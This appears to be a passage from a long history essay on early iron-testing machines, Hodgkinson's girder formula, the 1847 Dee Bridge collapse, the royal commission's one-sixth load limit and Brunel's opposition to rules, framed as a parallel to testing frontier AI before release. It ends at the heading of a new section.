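# Bridge failures, materials testing and the testing of frontier AI before release

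## Iron, loads and testing before the railway disasters

Between the 1840s and the 1890s, a series of railway bridges in Britain and the United States collapsed under trains. Experimenters were breaking materials in purpose-built machines more than a century before the first of these collapses, and from 1842 the British government could delay the opening of a railway that its inspector thought dangerous. This history partly contradicts the first step of a common account, in which the disasters led engineers to test their materials, the testing made bridges safe, and the testing of artificial intelligence (AI) may follow the same course from accident to working system.

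Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do or tends to do. A testing regime needs agreed tests, people to run them, pass marks, and consequences for failing. These requirements apply to iron as well as software, so we can use them to assess what Britain and the United States already had when the bridges began to fall.

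### Tension, compression and bending

An iron bar is in tension when a load pulls its ends apart and in compression when a load pushes them together. Stress is the load divided by the area of metal that carries it. For example, a ten-ton load hanging from a bar with a cross-section of two square inches produces a stress of five tons per square inch.

The bar also stretches. Up to a certain load, the elastic limit, the stretch grows roughly in proportion to the load and disappears when the load is removed. Beyond that limit, some of the stretch remains. Tate, in *On the Strength of Materials* (1850), put the stiffness of wrought iron at 24,900,000 pounds per square inch, a figure he took from the engineer Thomas Tredgold. At that stiffness, a pull of one ton per square inch lengthens a ten-foot bar by about a hundredth of an inch. That is too little to see with the naked eye, which may be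 one reason early testers so often recorded the breaking load and so little about how the piece behaved before it broke.

A beam in bending undergoes tension and compression together. Rest it on two supports, put a weight on the middle, and it sags: the fibres along the top shorten and those along the bottom lengthen. Somewhere between them runs a layer that does neither, the neutral axis. Tate's illustration is a timber beam with a very fine saw cut halfway through it, as far as the neutral axis, which leaves its strength almost unimpaired. (The cut has to be in the top, where the load squeezes it shut. The same cut in the bottom would open.)

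The stress in a beam is greatest at its upper and lower edges, so metal near the middle of the depth adds little strength. Beam makers therefore put more of the iron near the edges. Whewell, the Victorian historian of science, described the resulting shape as a broad flange along the top and another along the bottom, held apart by a vertical web.

How big each flange should be depends on the metal. The encyclopaedia article *iron and steel* separates cast iron from wrought iron and steel at a carbon content of 2.2 per cent. Wrought iron and steel contain less carbon than that and can be worked into shape by a smith or a rolling mill, while cast iron contains more and is shaped in a mould. Wrought iron has very little carbon. Steel has more than wrought iron but less than cast iron, and for most of the century it cost too much for bridges.

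Cast iron is brittle. It snaps with hardly any stretch beforehand, and a crack can run through the whole section in an instant. Wrought iron is ductile, so it stretches and bends a good deal before it breaks, and somebody may notice the trouble in time. By Tate's figures, cast iron resists crushing more than six times as well as it resists pulling, while wrought iron is nearly as strong one way as the other. A cast-iron beam is therefore in most danger along its bottom edge, where the load stretches it. Designers of early railway bridges still often used cast iron because it was cheaper than wrought iron, according to the Open University's *Early disasters*.

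### The factor of safety

A girder's factor of safety is its breaking load divided by the greatest load expected in use. If a girder would break at 60 tons and the heaviest load it will carry is 10 tons, the factor is six. *How To Compute The Dimensions And Form Of A Girder Or Beam*, an old handbook page on Chest of Books, gives a similar rule for cast-iron beams, which should bear more than six times the greatest weight that will be laid on them.

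The margin has to cover hidden flaws in the casting, the shaking of a moving train, and human error. It can also shrink as trains get heavier, even if the bridge itself doesn't change. If the trains on the girder that breaks at 60 tons grow from 10 tons to 15, the safety factor drops from six to four.

The breaking load is no more certain, because an engineer cannot measure it on a girder that is going into service without destroying the girder. He can break similar girders and calculate from the results, or he can put a proof load, well short of the breaking load, on the finished one. Molesworth's *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ* gives a test load of a third of the breaking weight and limits how far the girder may sag under it. Passing this test shows only that the girder has survived that load once. The engineer still has to calculate its breaking strength from tests in which other people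 broke other beams.

### Testing machines from 1729

A tensile test pulls a sample of material apart to measure how much load it bears and how far it stretches before it breaks. Leonardo da Vinci sketched an arrangement for testing iron wires. Galileo also tried tensile tests, and he reasoned that a structure grows weaker if all its dimensions increase in the same proportion. Petik (1979), in *The development of material testing machines*, dates the Dutch physicist Pieter van Musschenbroek's tensile testing machine to 1729. Musschenbroek also built machines for compression and bending tests.

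*Strong Foundations* (2023), a study of Musschenbroek's methods, describes his long series of experiments on many substances, in which he systematically varied the conditions and repeatedly pointed out the practical use of the results. It also suggests reading this work as part of the emergence of engineering as a discipline. Petik records that builders relied on Musschenbroek's strength figures when they put a retaining chain around the dome of St Peter's in Rome, which had cracked because the ground had shifted. Engineers went on using his published data for a long time.

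The next well-known machine also came from work on a dome. The architect Soufflot was building the Panthéon in Paris with an unfamiliar structure, and he wanted evidence to win over conservative opponents. In 1770 he had the strength of his stone measured on a compression tester that Gauthey had built. It had a wooden frame and an iron lever 2.3 metres long, which multiplied the force of the weights in its pan by 24. Its weakness was that the load rose in jumps as each weight was added. Rondelet, who finished the Panthéon, later replaced the lever's pivot bolt with a knife-edge, made the frame of iron, and added a screw-jack to keep the beam level as the stone gave way.

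The testing of metals lagged behind that of stone. The Frenchman Perronet had a machine for pulling, crushing and bending samples by 1758, but good figures for iron were still scarce when the House of Commons debated a cast-iron arch to replace Old London Bridge in 1799 and 1800. Thomas Young found the crushing strength of cast iron by squeezing a block an eighth of an inch square and a quarter of an inch long in a vice, then estimating the force after an allowance for friction. He got about 64 tons per square inch, or a load of roughly one ton on a block that size. It was only in 1818 that George Rennie measured breaking strengths with a reliable apparatus. Petik notes that his results agreed fairly well with Young's.

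Designers of chain suspension bridges needed figures on iron in tension, because a hanging chain carries its load only through tension. By the early 1830s they could look up comparisons of bar-iron chains with wire cables and rules for the thickness of the main chains.

The study of broken surfaces to learn how and why a part failed, now called fractography, also has roots well before the railways. People who worked with iron had long feared brittle metal. *Comment le XVIIe siècle percevait la rupture fragile des fers* (1994) discusses a French royal edict of 1640 that shows this worry. In 1722 the French naturalist Réaumur published a treatise on iron and steel after twelve years of work. According to EBSCO's *Réaumur Discovers Carbon's Role in Hardening Steel*, he was the first scientist to look at the crystalline structures of cast iron, wrought iron and steel through a microscope.

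Réaumur wanted to know which irons would turn into good steel, and found that the broken face of a bar was a good guide, mostly when viewed under a magnifying glass. He sorted irons into seven classes by their fractures, from large or thick flakes, through coarse and then fine grains, to a fibrous structure. He reported that irons with small grains made the best steel. His classes helped in choosing raw material, but they were not a method for the harder task of working out why a part had broken in service.

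### Hodgkinson's beams

The tests that mattered most to railway bridges took place in and around Manchester. Eaton Hodgkinson, a pawnbroker who had studied mathematics under the chemist John Dalton, wanted to find the shape of cast-iron beam that would carry the most for a given quantity of metal. According to Grace's Guide, he broke his first beams at the Salford foundry of William and James Hatton, and later ones with generous support from the firm of Fairbairn and Lillie. He presented his findings in 1830, and the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society printed them in 1831 as *Theoretical Experiments Researches to Ascertain the strength and Best Forms*, which ran to well over a hundred pages. In an early use of his findings, he worked with the engineer William Fairbairn on the iron beams of the Water Street bridge, which the Liverpool and Manchester Railway built between 1828 and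 1830.

His best section had a bottom flange with six times the area of the top one, a rule Van Cleve gives in *Girders Beams Lintels Etc*. Tate's condition for the strongest beam is that the top should be about to crush just as the bottom is about to tear. Cast iron is more than six times weaker in tension than in compression, so the bottom flange needs about six times as much metal.

Hodgkinson also gave engineers a formula for a beam resting on two supports with the load at its middle:

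breaking load = 26 × area of bottom flange × depth ÷ span

with the load in tons and the dimensions in inches. Take a girder 30 inches deep on a 30-foot span, with a bottom flange of 24 square inches. It should break under 26 × 24 × 30 ÷ 360, or 52 tons. With a factor of safety of six, it may carry a little under nine. Molesworth used a constant of 25 for the same case, and 50 for a load spread evenly along the girder.

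Tate's algebra gives a physical meaning to the 26 in Hodgkinson's formula. A load W at the middle of a span L bends the beam with a moment (force times leverage) of W × L ÷ 4. The bottom flange resists with a moment roughly equal to its area times the stress in it times the beam's depth. Setting the two moments equal gives W as four times the stress, times area, times depth, divided by span. Hodgkinson's 26 is then four times 6.5, so his formula implies a tensile strength for cast iron of 6.5 tons per square inch.

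So the constant applies only to one material and one family of shapes. In *An account of the construction of the Britannia and Conway tubular bridges*, Fairbairn describes testing a model of a new kind of bridge, a hollow tube of riveted wrought-iron plates, on a 75-foot span. Hodgkinson's formula, with the tube treated as cast iron, gave a breaking load of about 20 tons, but the model took 56.3 tons before its bottom plates tore apart. Fairbairn replaced the constant of 26 with one of about 73 and calculated that a tube six times as large in every dimension, with a 450-foot span, would break at 2,018 tons on top of its own weight.

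That is a large extrapolation, and Galileo's warning applies to it. Fairbairn checked it against the astronomer George Airy's rule that strength rises with the square of the size and weight with the cube. The rule gave about 2,120 tons, but that figure included half the tube's own weight. The model weighed just over 5 tons, so the full-size tube, at 216 times that, would weigh more than 1,100 tons. Subtracting half of this weight leaves a carrying capacity of some 1,560 tons, about a quarter less than the formula gave.

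Tate, a contemporary of Hodgkinson, wrote that the cast-iron formula could scarcely count as a mathematical deduction, though he thought it exact enough for beams close in shape to the ones Hodgkinson had broken. To see how much shape mattered, he took seven of Hodgkinson's beams and divided each breaking load by the beam's total cross-sectional area and its depth. The results would have been the same for every beam if shape made no difference, but they ranged from 355 to 505.

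In *On Mr. Hodgkinson's experiments on Cast Iron Girders*, Thomas Webster, secretary of the Institution of Civil Engineers, raised a more fundamental objection in 1837, that the experiments aimed entirely at finding breaking weights. Many of the records began close to the elastic limit, so there was little evidence of how the beams behaved under the moderate loads they would carry in use. Where readings at lower loads did exist, the beams with the big bottom flange seemed to leave the elastic range sooner than beams with equal flanges. Webster suggested that any advantage of the new shape might lie in surviving a breach of the elastic limit, "a state of things which ought never to be contemplated".

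His evidence was thin, as he partly admitted, but his complaint was sound. A test to destruction applies a rising load once, while a railway girder takes a smaller load every time a train passes, for years. Hodgkinson's constant did not account for this repeated loading.

### The Franklin Institute and exploding boilers

A run of boiler explosions on American steamboats led to one large programme of materials testing before 1847. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanic arts, appointed a committee to find out why the boilers were exploding. The committee had no money for experiments, so it planned to rely on questionnaires. The Secretary of the Treasury, Samuel Ingham, read about the work in a newspaper and offered to pay for experiments. The scientist Alexander Dallas Bache drew up a list that would cost about $1,500. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of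 An Explosion* calls this the first time the federal government advanced funds for private research.

One group studied the boilers themselves. It built a small glass one to watch the water inside and a larger one of iron, and burst others in an abandoned quarry. One boiler exploded even though the group raised the pressure slowly, which contradicted steamboat men's belief that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst a boiler. The group also found that adding water lowered the pressure, and adding more lowered it further. One reputable engineer had taught that water let into an overheated boiler would flash into steam and blow it apart.

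The other group, under the chemist and inventor Walter Johnson, tested boiler materials. Johnson had no American precedent to work from, so he designed his own apparatus to measure the effect of high temperatures on cast iron, wrought iron, cast steel and copper. Heat was the right thing to vary because a boiler plate has to hold its strength next to a fire. The institute kept his testing machine, which may be the oldest surviving one in the world. The two groups took almost seven years. Their report on explosions went to the House of Representatives in 1836 and the one on materials in 1837.

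The institute also proposed inspection and certification of boilers, minimum standards for safety devices and operators, and penalties for breaking the rules. These proposals came close to a full testing regime. Congress was not interested, and passed its first steamboat law, a weak one, only in 1838, after another explosion.

Disasters led to testing here, but they were not necessary for it. Soufflot ran tests to win an argument about a church, and Hodgkinson ran them to get more strength from less iron.

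### What a railway inspector could do

British law took a separate approach to safety, which was to inspect the finished line. The *Railway Regulation Act 1840* (text from vLex) required a company to give the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, a month's notice before opening a railway. Its section headed *Board of Trade may appoint Persons to inspect Railways* let the Board send an inspector, who could enter at any reasonable time and examine the track, stations, works, buildings, engines and carriages. The Board could not appoint anyone who had been a railway director, or had held a paid or trusted post in a railway company, within the previous year. Anyone who wilfully obstructed an inspector risked a fine of up to £10, or prison if they did not pay.

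The inspector could not stop an opening, because none of the Act's 22 sections gave the Board power to delay one. A company that had served its notice and waited out the month could carry passengers whatever the inspector thought.

Parliament changed that on 30 July 1842. Under the *Railway Regulation Act 1842*, a company had to give a month's notice before it carried passengers, and at least ten days' notice of when the line would be complete and ready for inspection. If the inspector then reported in writing that opening would endanger the public, the Board could order a postponement of up to a month. It could renew the order after each further inspection if the inspector still reported danger. An order was binding only if the Board sent the company a copy of the inspector's report with it. A company that opened in defiance of an order forfeited £20 a day.

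This power to keep a line shut was held by people independent of the companies, and it was in force nearly five years before the Dee Bridge fell. Its weakness was that an inspector could object only to "the Incompleteness of the Works or permanent Way" (the finished track) or to an insufficient establishment for working the line (staff, for example). A bridge that was complete but too weak does not clearly fall under either ground. The Act's sections on inspection set no test load or factor of safety, and they did not require a company to show that anyone had tested its iron. An inspector could ask for these things, but if he did not think to, he had to rely on what he could see and on his experience.

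### What was new after 1847

By the start of 1847 Britain had testing machines, published strengths for iron, a formula for the most common kind of girder, and an inspector at the opening of each new passenger line. The law did not link these, and there was no agreed test that a girder had to pass. A company could forfeit money for opening a line without notice or against an order, or for wilfully failing to report a serious accident, but the sections on inspection set no penalty for weak iron.

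Americans were under even less pressure to act on a calculation. In 1846 a panel of prominent engineers recommended Nathaniel Rider's bridge of cast and wrought iron at the American Institute's fair in New York, and it won the gold medal. In November 1847 the bridge engineer Squire Whipple published calculations showing that some of the wrought iron in one of Rider's bridges would be under more than 26,000 pounds per square inch with a load of 1,000 pounds per foot of track. His own designs carried twice that load at 10,000 pounds per square inch. Griggs (2019), in *Rider Bridge Failure, New York & Erie Railroad 1850*, thinks Rider probably worked by rule of thumb. Railways kept buying Rider's bridges. On 31 July 1850 one in Pennsylvania collapsed under a freight train, which fell into a creek, killing three men. The bridge had been declared perfectly safe after an inspection a week earlier.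 The railroad's directors then gave up all iron bridges, including those Whipple had built.

Tensile tests, the examination of fractures, strength formulas and government inspection all existed before the bridge disasters. The bridge over the Dee at Chester had passed a government inspection before it collapsed under a passenger train on 24 May 1847. In the decades after the disasters, David Kirkaldy set up an independent testing business in London, and researchers ran long experiments on fatigue, the failure of metal under many repetitions of a load that would be harmless once. Buyers also began to use acceptance specifications, which list the tests that material must pass before they take it.

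## The Dee Bridge collapse and the royal commission, 1847 to 1849

The Chester and Holyhead Railway first planned to cross the Dee at Chester on five brick arches. According to William Pole, an engineer writing in the 1860s in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, work on the piles had begun when Stephenson, the railway's engineer, started to doubt that the riverbed would hold and changed the design to three iron spans. Dujack adds in *The Fall of Cast Iron and the Rise of Industrial Regulation* that shipping interests had objected to the arches. The new design had openings of 98 feet, but founders could not safely cast a beam longer than about 35 feet.

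### A girder in three pieces

Stephenson therefore bolted three castings end to end to make each girder. The bridge had twelve girders, two under each of its two tracks on each of the three spans. Each girder was 3 feet 9 inches deep, about one twenty-sixth of its span, and had much more iron in the bottom flange than in the top, as Hodgkinson had advised.

Wrought-iron rods ran along both sides of each girder, forming a chain of three long links. The middle link lay level with the bottom of the casting. The outer links sloped up to brackets at the girder's ends, where bolts held them about four feet above the top flange. Workmen tightened the chain with screws until it pressed upwards on the casting, so that it would carry part of the load like the chain of a suspension bridge.

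Engineers called this a trussed girder. Stephenson and George Bidder had built the first, 60 feet long, in about 1839, and others had followed without a collapse. According to *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), the Dee spans were nearly ten feet longer than any earlier ones. The track lay on planks over oak joists, which simply rested on the inner lip of the bottom flange, so all the weight of the deck and the trains bore on one side of each girder.

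General Charles Pasley, the government inspector, passed the bridge on 20 October 1846, although he disliked this kind of trussing. In American Scientist (2004), the engineer Henry Petroski cites the historian James Sutherland, who says Pasley virtually admitted that he had approved the bridge because so many like it were already standing. At about the time of the inspection, three trains coupled together, weighing some 90 tons, crossed the bridge as a public show of its strength.

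One warning came before the bridge opened, when one of the castings cracked. Stephenson blamed a fault at the foundry, propped the girder and had a new section cast. Painters working on the bridge also noticed how far the girders sagged under trains, and one of them measured 5½ inches with his ruler (Petroski, 2007, *Why Things Break*). The girders had sagged at most 2½ inches under a stationary load in tests at the foundry. Stephenson and his staff apparently never heard about the painters' measurements.

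### The evening of 24 May

Stephenson inspected the Dee Bridge on 24 May 1847, on his way to Bangor, and saw nothing wrong. The bridge had a timber deck, and cinders from an engine had recently burnt down a bridge on the Great Western Railway, so he ordered five inches of broken stone ballast to protect the planks. Workmen spread it that afternoon. Most accounts put the extra weight at about 18 tons. Six trains had crossed safely earlier in the day.

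The first train over the new ballast was the 6.15 from Chester, with 25 passengers. The engine had crossed two spans and was in the middle of the third when the driver felt the bridge sinking and opened the throttle. The southern girder broke into three pieces and the carriages fell 36 feet into the river. Only the engine stayed on the line. The driver took it to the next station to raise the alarm, then drove back over the other track to stop any more trains. Four passengers and the fireman died.

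### The strength of one girder

Henry Robertson, the engineer of the Shrewsbury line, whose passengers used the bridge, brought a calculation to the inquest. He used Hodgkinson's formula, and it is easy to follow him. The span is 1,176 inches and the depth is 45, so

breaking load = 26 × area of bottom flange × 45 ÷ 1,176

Since 26 × 45 is 1,170, each square inch of bottom flange adds almost exactly one ton of strength. Robertson used two versions of the formula and got 61¼ and 56 tons, which would fit a bottom flange of roughly 60 square inches.

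He then added up the load on the pair of girders under one track. A weight spread evenly along a girder bends it only half as much as the same weight at the middle, so he halved the platform and the ballast. He counted the engine and tender at nearly their full weight. His figures, as Grace's Guide reprints them from a newspaper, were these:

| Load on one span of one track | Weight in tons | Equivalent at the middle, in tons |
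|---|---|---|
| Platform, rails and chains | 19.3 | 9.65 |
| Engine and tender | 33.5 | 32 |
| New ballast | 25 | 12.5 |
| Total | 77.8 | 54.15 |

Each girder therefore carried about 27 tons, against a breaking load of 56. That is a factor of safety of just over two. Robertson said that engineers normally allowed a third or a quarter of the breaking load. At a third, the pair could safely carry 37 tons, and the platform and engine came to more than 41 before anyone had laid a stone of ballast. (The newspaper has him taking a quarter, but his arithmetic uses a third. A quarter would have allowed only 28 tons.)

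Robertson left out the weight of the girders themselves. If each weighed about 20 tons, the factor falls to 1.5, the figure Velez gives for the castings without help from the rods. The formula also leaves out conditions that Hodgkinson did not test. He had broken much shorter beams, under still loads placed squarely over the middle, with no bolted joints, no rods and no load resting on one lip. His constant also assumes that a beam fails when its bottom flange tears.

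Even a factor of 1.5 is above one, so by this arithmetic the girder should have held. The October crossing is stronger evidence, because the bridge carried 90 tons. If all of that load stood on one span, it was equivalent to 45 tons at the middle, or nearly 55 with the platform, which is as much as Robertson's total for the evening of the accident. Either the girder had weakened in the seven months between the crossing and the accident, or it failed in a way that the formula did not cover.

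### Why it broke

Stephenson told the inquest that a sideways blow from the tender, not the load, had broken the girder. He thought that a wheel had broken first and the tender had then come off the rails. Three well-known railway engineers, Joseph Locke, Charles Vignoles and Thomas Gooch, supported him. The tender did leave the rails. An extract from the accident report, reproduced by the University of Liverpool, describes it as standing upright on the far bank, three feet off the track, after scraping hard along a parapet wall.

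But a tender could end up in the same place if the engine dragged it out of a falling span. The driver had felt the bridge sink under him. Thomas Jones, a milkman watching from another bridge about 700 yards away, said he saw a crack open from the bottom of the girder before the tender jumped. Robertson said the other supposed traces of a derailment, such as paint on the tender and a broken carriage wheel, could all be disproved. The jury unanimously rejected the theory that a sideways blow had caused the collapse.

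The government's own investigators, Captain John Simmons of the Royal Engineers and the civil engineer James Walker, reported on 15 June that the bridge was strong enough if the casting and the rods shared the load equally. Neither was strong enough alone, and it was very hard to make sure that they shared it, partly because cast and wrought iron stretch by different amounts. The royal commission that followed put the stiffness of cast iron under small loads at about 13.9 million pounds per square inch, according to e-rara's *Railway*, an encyclopaedia article of the period. That is little more than half of Tate's figure for wrought iron.

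The position of the rods made things worse. When a girder sags, its ends tilt inwards, and brackets that stand four feet above it swing towards each other. This can slacken the rods, and Simmons found loose rods on the track that was still standing. Tight rods would instead have pulled the brackets together and squeezed the top flange, which had the least metal. Pole was sure this had happened. He thought the two fractures had the form typical of a top flange that had given way under compression, and that nobody had noticed it at the time. But Robertson had told the jury about the metal bulging out at the top of the break.

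Stephenson seems never to have withdrawn his derailment theory, but he acted as though the design was at fault. He fitted cast-iron struts between the ends of the rods on his other trussed bridges. In 1859 he wrote that the casting in a trussed girder might break before the rods had done half their work, and that engineers should avoid mixing two systems in this way.

The top flange could also have buckled sideways without being crushed. A thin ruler pressed at both ends bows sideways under a force far too small to crush the wood, and a long, narrow flange in compression can do the same. At the Dee, the joists also twisted each girder by bearing on one lip. Petroski describes sideways buckling as the prevailing explanation of recent decades. It would account for a girder failing at about half its calculated strength, and it fits Robertson's bulging metal reasonably well. The evidence for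 it is mainly the girder's shape and loading, since nobody at the time reported seeing a girder twist.

Simmons and Walker had also suspected gradual damage. They wrote that cast-iron girders lose strength when they repeatedly carry a large share of their breaking load. More than 150 years later, Peter Lewis of the Open University and his colleague Gagg returned to this idea. They noticed that the girders had a decorative hollow moulding (a cavetto) in the corner between the web and the bottom flange. They made a polymer scale model of the section, bent one lip as the joists had done, and examined it in a polariscope, which uses polarised light to show where stress is concentrated. The stress was concentrated at the sharp corners of the moulding. On their account, a crack started there from a small flaw and grew a little with each train until the girder could no longer carry the load.

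Fatigue best explains why the bridge survived in October and fell in May, and it also fits the casting that cracked before the opening. But the model shows only where a crack would be likely to start, which is weaker evidence than an actual crack. Parts of the girder were lost in the river, and Petroski warns that investigators can seldom prove such theories once the structure is gone. The derailment is the only explanation that the evidence clearly counts against, and the others are compatible with one another. A girder that had little strength to spare, a growing crack and a twisting load might have lasted some time longer if nobody had put the stone on it.

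### An inspectorate without responsibility

The coroner steered the jury away from finding Stephenson negligent, and it returned a verdict of accidental death. It added that the girder had been too weak for "quick trains", and that the other eleven, cast from the same pattern, were just as dangerous. The jury had heard from witnesses that more than a hundred similar bridges were in use or under construction. It called them all unsafe and asked the government for an inquiry that would either condemn the design or prove it safe. The coroner replied that only the finding on the deaths counted as a verdict, but that he would pass the rest on.

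The Commissioners of Railways had overseen the lines since 1846. On 23 June they wrote to the companies asking for the dimensions of every iron bridge. They hoped the companies would strengthen any doubtful bridges and slow their trains in the meantime, but they had little power to make them do so. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a speaker told the Commons the next day that the Commissioners could investigate an accident and then make recommendations to the company. Most companies sent in their returns, which fill three volumes at The National Archives.

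A few days later the Commissioners published a minute refusing all responsibility for the strength of iron structures that their inspectors had passed. They explained that the inspectors could make only a superficial examination and had no proper control over the design. This fairly described what Pasley had been able to do. The minute also meant that a bridge could pass official inspection without anyone in government vouching for its strength.

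The companies propped up their bridges. Timber supports at Chester divided each span into three lengths of about 30 feet, which tripled its strength by Hodgkinson's formula. Simmons tested the propped bridge in March 1848 with heavily loaded trains and two large engines, at speeds of up to 40 miles an hour. The greatest sag in any 30-foot length was three-sixteenths of an inch. A local newspaper remarked that the iron girders were now just dead weight on a wooden bridge. Thorpe's *An early railway disaster in the parliamentary papers* describes similar props at Stephenson's bridge over the Ouse in York, where the pockets that held them are still visible.

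On 27 August 1847, 95 days after the collapse, a royal warrant appointed a commission on the use of iron in railway structures, giving the jury the inquiry it had asked for. The members included Lord Wrottesley, the Cambridge professor Robert Willis, George Rennie, who had measured the strength of iron in 1818, and Hodgkinson.

### Repeated bending and moving loads

The commission bent iron repeatedly and also tested full-size girders. Velez reports, second-hand, that cast iron which held up well under a constant load tended to fail in fewer than 900 cycles of a varying one. The number must depend on how far each cycle bends the metal, but 900 is not far from what a railway bridge might undergo in months of use. At six trains a day, the Dee Bridge would have carried about 1,200 trains across its two tracks between early November and late May.

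According to Petroski, the commission also saw "a peculiar crystalline fracture and loss of tenacity" in the broken beams, which encouraged a popular theory that iron turns crystalline in service.

Willis studied whether a train bends a bridge more when it is moving than when it is standing still. Confusingly, the surviving Dee girders sagged less under a moving locomotive than under a standing one, although the whole structure shook. Willis ran loads across bars at various speeds and worked out an equation for the path that a moving weight should follow. He could not solve it, so he took it to the Cambridge mathematician George Stokes. Stokes describes this at the start of *Discussion of a Differential Equation relating to the Breaking of Railway Bridges*, which Cambridge University Press reissued online in 2010.

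The analysis starts with a still weight W on a beam of length 2a. At a distance x from one end, the weight pushes the beam down by

y = c × W × (2ax − x²)²

where c depends on the beam's stiffness. At the middle, x equals a, and the sag there, called S, is c × W × a⁴. Measuring S therefore fixes c. Now let the weight move along the beam at speed V. Gravity pulls it down, the beam pushes it up in proportion to how far it has sunk, and the difference between the two forces bends its path:

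d²y/dx² = g/V² − (g × a⁴ × y) ÷ (V² × S × (2ax − x²)²)

The first term on the right is gravity and the second is the push from the beam. This version treats the beam itself as weightless. Even so, Stokes could solve it exactly only for certain values of a single number, β:

β = 24.15 × l² ÷ (V² × S)

Here l is the length of the bridge in feet, V is in feet per second and S is in inches. A long, stiff bridge with slow trains has a high β, and speed then adds little to the sag, about S ÷ β. Stokes also solved the opposite case, a heavy bridge with a load of negligible mass. On a real railway the two masses are similar, and he could not solve that case. In a rough table from e-rara that combines the two effects, the extra sag is about 6 per cent when β is 100, 10 per cent at 50, 18 per cent at 20, and 55 per cent at 5.

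We can apply this to the Dee Bridge. Simmons thought the train was travelling at about 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet per second. If the train would have made the bridge sag 2½ inches when standing still, β is about 48 and speed adds about 10 per cent. If that sag was 5 inches, speed adds about 16 per cent. The increase is larger on a short bridge. For a 20-foot span with half an inch of sag, at the same speed, β is 10 and the table gives an increase of 31 per cent.

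On these figures, speed alone did not bring down a girder with a factor of safety of 1.5 or more. The jury had overstated the effect of fast trains, at least for a span this long. But the figures gave designers of short bridges a reason to allow for speed, and some idea of how much.

### One-sixth of the breaking load

The commission produced a 435-page volume. Pole says it reported in July 1848, but most other accounts give 1849. Its main recommendation was that the greatest load on a railway bridge should never exceed one-sixth of the stationary weight that would break the beam when placed at its centre. Rail Engineer describes this as a limit on the live load, meaning the weight of the trains.

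The Dee Bridge would have failed this test badly from the first day. One-sixth of 56 tons is a little over nine, so the pair of girders would have been allowed less than 19 tons at the middle, and the engine and tender alone came to 32. Under the customary limit of one-third, which Robertson used, the bridge had looked slightly overloaded before the ballast was added.

The commission was more cautious about design. It said that trussed girders needed the greatest skill and care, because cast and wrought iron expand and stretch differently. It thought wrought-iron plate girders promising, but would not give an opinion on them because nobody yet knew how they would stand up to years of vibration and temperature changes. It also complained that engineers' practices differed widely on important matters.

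None of this became law. Companies could ignore the one-sixth limit without breaking any rule, and the inspectors' powers stayed the same. Stephenson had told the commissioners that a collection of facts would be very valuable, but that drawing conclusions from them and binding engineers to those conclusions would "hamper the profession very much". The commissioners agreed that any law on the forms and proportions of iron structures would be "highly inexpedient".

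An inspector could still force changes to a design. In 1850 Stephenson built a wrought-iron tube, narrower at the top than at the bottom, to carry trains over the river Aire. The inspector objected to the narrow top after the bridge had opened, and the top plates had to be cut along their whole length so that a strip of iron could be inserted. Pole calls the operation delicate and unprecedented, and says it worked perfectly.

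### Brunel's objection

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, engineer of the Great Western Railway, was the fiercest opponent of rules. His son recorded that Brunel called the inquiry "The Commission for Stopping Further Improvements in Bridge Building". Brunel wrote to the commissioners that he was sorry they had asked for his opinion.

In his letter, Brunel argued that a commission collects careful findings along with hasty opinions and publishes them all with the same authority. He thought an engineer could do better by making his own inquiries. Most of the letter is about official rules for building bridges, which Brunel thought would turn "the prejudices or errors of today" into law. He expected that leading engineers, too busy to keep fighting such rules, would give up trying to improve on them, and that bad engineers would use compliance to excuse even the grossest blunders.

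Brunel's example was cast iron. He argued that everyone then thought it treacherous and preferred wrought iron, but that founders might one day learn to cast it in large, sound pieces, and a rule written in the 1840s would then be worse than useless. He had no special attachment to the material. About a year later he wrote that cast-iron girder bridges were "always giving trouble" and that he avoided them when he could.

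Later events supported him in one important respect. Engineers never developed large, reliable cast-iron girders, and within a few years of the inquiry wrought-iron plate girders were in general use. These came out of private experiments that Stephenson, Fairbairn and Hodgkinson had begun in 1845 for the Britannia and Conway bridges. Stephenson had finished a small bridge of this kind at Chalk Farm in London in March 1847, two months before the Dee collapse. The commissioners had declined to judge the design, and to write binding rules on form in 1849 they would have had to guess about the type that was about to replace all the others.

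Official requirements could also push engineers towards risky designs. Hansard's *Railway Accidents* records that at the inquest Locke put much of the blame on the Admiralty, the Board of Trade and the Commissioners of Railways, in a complaint about wide spans. Sir George Clerk replied in the Commons on 11 June 1847 that the letter Locke and others had sent the year before was about bridges over turnpike roads and dealt with openings 35 feet wide and 16 feet high (Hansard for that day). Clearances like these favour a flat girder rather than an arch, because an arch's curve takes up headroom.

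The Board of Trade later adopted a rule with the kind of fault Brunel expected. It limited the stress in iron bridges to five tons per square inch. According to Velez, Fairbairn complained in 1864 that this was vague and did not distinguish between tension and compression. That might not matter much for wrought iron, which is nearly as strong in tension as in compression. But if applied literally to the bottom flange of a cast-iron girder, the rule would allow about three-quarters of the 6.5 tons per square inch at which Hodgkinson's constant implies the metal tears.

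The Dee Bridge itself fits Brunel's argument less well. Britain had no official rules on girders in 1846, but engineers had still settled on a standard form with a serious error. They copied it from one railway line to the next, making the span a little longer each time. Pasley approved the Dee Bridge because earlier bridges of this form had not fallen down. Sutherland calls this "group myopia" among the most distinguished engineers of the day. Brunel relied on competing engineers and public opinion to eliminate bad designs, and here they did so only after five people had died.

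Brunel also treated all rules alike. A law requiring trussed girders, or banning plate girders, would have done the harm he feared. But the one-sixth limit prescribed no shape or material, and an inventor with a better girder could have met it more easily than anyone else. A duty to test a new type of girder before passengers used it would have left designers just as free. The commissioners rejected legislation on "forms and proportions", where Brunel's objection was strongest, but they did not require a margin of strength or a test either.

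Competition mainly affects new bridges. Once wrought iron was available, few engineers would have chosen a long cast-iron girder, but thousands of tons of cast iron were already carrying trains, and replacing it cost money. For short spans, the simple cast-iron girder remained the cheapest and most common iron bridge. Between the 1860s and the 1880s, cast-iron railway bridges collapsed at Bull Bridge in Derbyshire, Wootton in Warwickshire and Inverythan in Aberdeenshire.

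A compulsory one-sixth limit might not have prevented all of these. It would have given old girders more spare strength as trains grew heavier, but a calculation from a girder's outside dimensions cannot reveal a hole inside the casting, and Pole thought hidden flaws almost inevitable in large castings. The jury at Chester had considered no cast-iron girder bridge safe for fast or passenger trains, with or without rods. Britain's railways began removing such bridges systematically only after another girder broke, at Norwood Junction.

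## Broken axles and the study of repeated loading, 1842 to 1870

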